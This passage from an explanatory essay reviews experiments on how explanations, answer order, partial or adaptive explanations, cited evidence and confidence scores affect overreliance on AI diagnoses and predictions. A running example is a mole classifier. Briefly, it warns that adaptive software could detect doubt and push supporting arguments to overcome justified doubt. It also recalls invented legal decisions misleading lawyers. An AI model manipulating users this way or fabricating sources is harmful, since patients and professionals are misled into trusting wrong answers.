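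The standard output also included some explanation. In the researchers' example, it mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the signs of cancer elsewhere in the body before giving a diagnosis. The experiment therefore compared long reasoning with short reasoning, so it can't show how much an explanation adds to a prediction given without one.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

Expertise is the most obvious difference. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own field. The primary-care doctors averaged six years of practice and were diagnosing skin conditions, some of them uncommon, from a single photograph. The radiologists were therefore more likely to know whether a reason supported the diagnosis.

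Radiologists could also check more of the reasoning than lay people could. In one case, GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. Part of its reasoning was that the patient had been blind in that eye for several years. A radiologist could find this fact in the case description and decide how much it mattered. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but lacks the knowledge to decide how much it matters.

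The experiments also produced their explanations differently. Xu and colleagues used a language model to justify whatever a separate image classifier had predicted, so the explanations were unlikely to expose a mistake. In the radiology experiment, the same model produced the reasoning and the diagnosis, so a gap in the reasoning could be a sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

The results for doctors may not conflict, since chance could explain both the smaller gain from written explanations in dermatology and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning when the advice was equally good. Neither experiment measured how much effort it took to check the reasons. Researchers would have to test the verification account in medicine by giving doctors identical advice with reasons that are easy or hard to check, and seeing how often they reject wrong advice.

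### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people use explanations to form an opinion rather than to test one, making them form an opinion first might help. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people followed fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may be a problem for companies that want customers to enjoy their products.

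Xu and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Among doctors with written explanations, the share they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the study divided 153 doctors among eight groups, so that difference is about four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either doctors or lay people. Columbia DBMI overstates these results by presenting the order as mattering almost as much as expertise.

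In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw its predictions immediately, and the others had to make their own first. Those who answered first followed wrong AI predictions significantly more often, whether or not they saw explanations, which is the opposite of what supporters of deciding first would expect.

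The researchers found this surprising. People who had already worked on an answer seem to have been more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. It may also matter that participants got no feedback and no bonus for being right, so they had little reason to defend their first answers. Every measurement of overreliance used the same four student cases, and other cases might give a different result.

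Earlier studies that Spillner and colleagues cite mostly favour having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to give their own answer first. But research on diagnostic support cited by Spitzer and colleagues found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and helped little afterwards. An early suggestion may raise possibilities that a doctor would otherwise miss, but it may also be harder to reject when it is wrong. Which effect matters more probably depends on how often the AI is right and how well the doctor would do alone.

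This evidence doesn't establish that the provisional decision in the mole classifier's sample instructions will reduce overreliance, but the clinic can still use that decision to measure how the tool affects doctors' judgments.

### Partial and adaptive explanations

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments with 474 people in total. One group looked for the shortest route through a network, and the other corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanations, but full explanations reduced it more.

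This result fits the verification account. People can check a route or a spelling correction once someone points it out, so removing part of the explanation only makes checking harder. Partial explanations might work better when a full one is persuasive but hard to check, as in the skin experiment, though these two experiments did not test that. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more from explanations, so asking for more effort may help least with users who already tend to accept whatever they see.

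A system could instead adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* reports experiments in which lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with an AI's help. The system gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

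These are the best results, not the average ones, but the idea addresses a weakness of ordinary explanations. A doctor who already trusts the mole classifier too much does not need another reason to agree with it, but she might benefit from reading that a harmless mole would also be unusual in a patient of this age.

However, the system has to estimate the user's trust, and a provider could misuse that estimate. Software that detects doubt and responds with supporting arguments can also overcome justified doubt. The arguments against the AI's answer are therefore more valuable to patients than the supporting ones, but a provider probably has less commercial reason to build that part of the system.

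Xu and colleagues suggest adapting the procedure as well as the explanation. For example, the software could request a second doctor's opinion whenever the AI's answer substantially changes the first doctor's assessment. Unlike an explanation, this would not require the first doctor to judge the AI's reasons. Xu and colleagues did not test the idea, and it would miss any case in which the first doctor had already made the same mistake as the AI.

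### Sources and evidence

Showing people the evidence behind an answer can make checking easier than describing the AI's reasoning does. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on whether claims were true. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict before deciding whether to use it or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

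Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, whether its confidence was high or low, and whether or not there was a written explanation. But they used the documents less when there was an explanation, and went back to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate. A convincing explanation may therefore discourage people from checking the evidence that could reveal its mistakes.

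In an early trial without a time limit, several people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question so that people had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict. If users have to read all the evidence, they are doing the task themselves and gain little from the AI.

A precise citation can make an answer easier to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how a chatbot calculated each figure in its answer. In the paper's example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchases between filling the cart and checking out. When the reader points at the figure, she sees that 67.3% of these visitors put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout.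 She can tell that 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Of those who put something in their cart, about 47% gave up.

Law and colleagues tested these citations in two experiments with 90 people each. Compared with no explanation, citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and wrong claims as less accurate, whereas most of the explanations described so far moved judgments of right and wrong answers in the same direction. However, participants only rated claims and made no decisions based on them. The fact-checking version of the tool also recalculates each figure and marks wrong ones in red, so some participants may have relied on those marks instead of checking the steps.

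Ordinary links to web pages can also help. Law and colleagues cite an experiment in which clickable sources made people rely more on a language model's right answers and less on its wrong ones. But as Warren and colleagues point out, participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers had chosen accurate sources. The links alone may have reassured people, in which case a bad or invented source could mislead them, as the invented decisions misled the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

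For the mole classifier, the nearest equivalent to a source is a set of similar photographs with their biopsy results. The results are evidence about those earlier moles, but the doctor still has to decide whether the similarity is medically relevant. In the skin experiment, compared with written explanations, similar images raised lay people's accuracy less when the AI was right and lowered it less when the AI was wrong.

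### Confidence shown with each output

A confidence score gives no reason for an answer, but it can help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose the mole classifier's provider divides the 3,060 moles that the tool cleared in the sample test into two groups by confidence. The tool was highly confident about 2,560 of them, of which four were melanomas, and less confident about the other 500, of which 16 were melanomas. A doctor who rechecked every cleared mole would examine 153 moles for each melanoma the tool missed. If she rechecked only the less confident results, she would examine about 31 for each one and could catch up to 16 of the 20 missed melanomas.

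This works only if the tool's mistakes are concentrated among its less confident results. A provider can test that on old photographs, but the finding may not hold for new kinds of input. A classifier trained without photographs of toenails could label one "not suspicious" with 95% confidence. The instructions for use should therefore state how often the tool was right at each level of confidence, and for which patients and photographs.

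Studies cited by Warren and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when a system communicated its uncertainty as a number or with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Spillner and colleagues describe the wider evidence as contradictory, since in some experiments confidence scores or explanations increased overreliance or had no effect on trust. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores.

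The skin experiment suggests that a confidence score alone won't stop people from following bad advice. Lay people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence still lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when the prediction was wrong, and they may not have known what to do with the score. Someone looking at a mole at home could more easily act on a sentence such as "The tool is often wrong about moles like this one, so show it to a doctor," because she wouldn't need to understand the score, the photograph or the classifier.
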